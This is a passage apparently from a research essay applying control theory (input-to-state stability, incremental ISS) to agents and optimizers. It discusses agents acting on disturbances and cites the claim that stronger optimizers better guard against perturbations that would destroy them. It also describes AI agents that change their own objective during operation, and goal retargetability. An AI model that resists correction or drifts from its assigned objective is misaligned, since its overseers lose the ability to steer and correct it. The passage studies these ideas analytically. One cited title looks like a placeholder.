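Some goals have no final state. A traveller who wants to go as fast as possible can always try to go faster. Several commenters suggested replacing the target set with a ranking of states, but Flint worried that one could then find a ranking that makes any system an optimizer. For tasks that follow a path, a different extension is available. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which studies controllers that learn by imitation, uses *incremental* ISS. It compares two trajectories x and z of the same system, with inputs d and e:

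|x(t) − z(t)| ≤ β(|x(0) − z(0)|, t) + γ(‖d − e‖).

If z is the path the system should follow, this bounds how far x strays from it.

A capable agent may also act on the disturbance. Someone who feels a draught can close the window, but in the equation x' = −kx + d the state has no influence on d. Including the window in the system solves this, because the disturbance is then the wind that blows the window open, and closing it is part of the correction. *draft the optimization toolbox* predicts that more powerful optimizers will be better at guarding against perturbations that would otherwise destroy them. A gain calculated for a fixed d would not measure this ability.

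*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) extends the state in this way for AI agents inside control loops. Its model includes the agent's memory and the outputs of its tools, and lets the agent change its controller or even its objective during operation. If the objective moves slowly, we can treat its speed as a disturbance and calculate the lag. If the agent adopts an unrelated objective, its distance from the old target may stay large forever, in which case no bound on that distance is informative. The agent may still be as stable around its new target as it was around the old one.

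Retargetability causes the same difficulty without any decision by the agent. Changing a few bits can send Flint's robot to a different destination, so a tiny perturbation can cause a large, lasting error relative to the original target. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* suggests that it may be hard for a pattern to be both robust and retargetable. For example, a Turing machine that takes its goal from its input is not robust to surroundings that change the input. A household thermostat has the same weakness, since turning its dial from 20 to 25 °C takes almost no force, and the regulator then holds the new temperature despite draughts.
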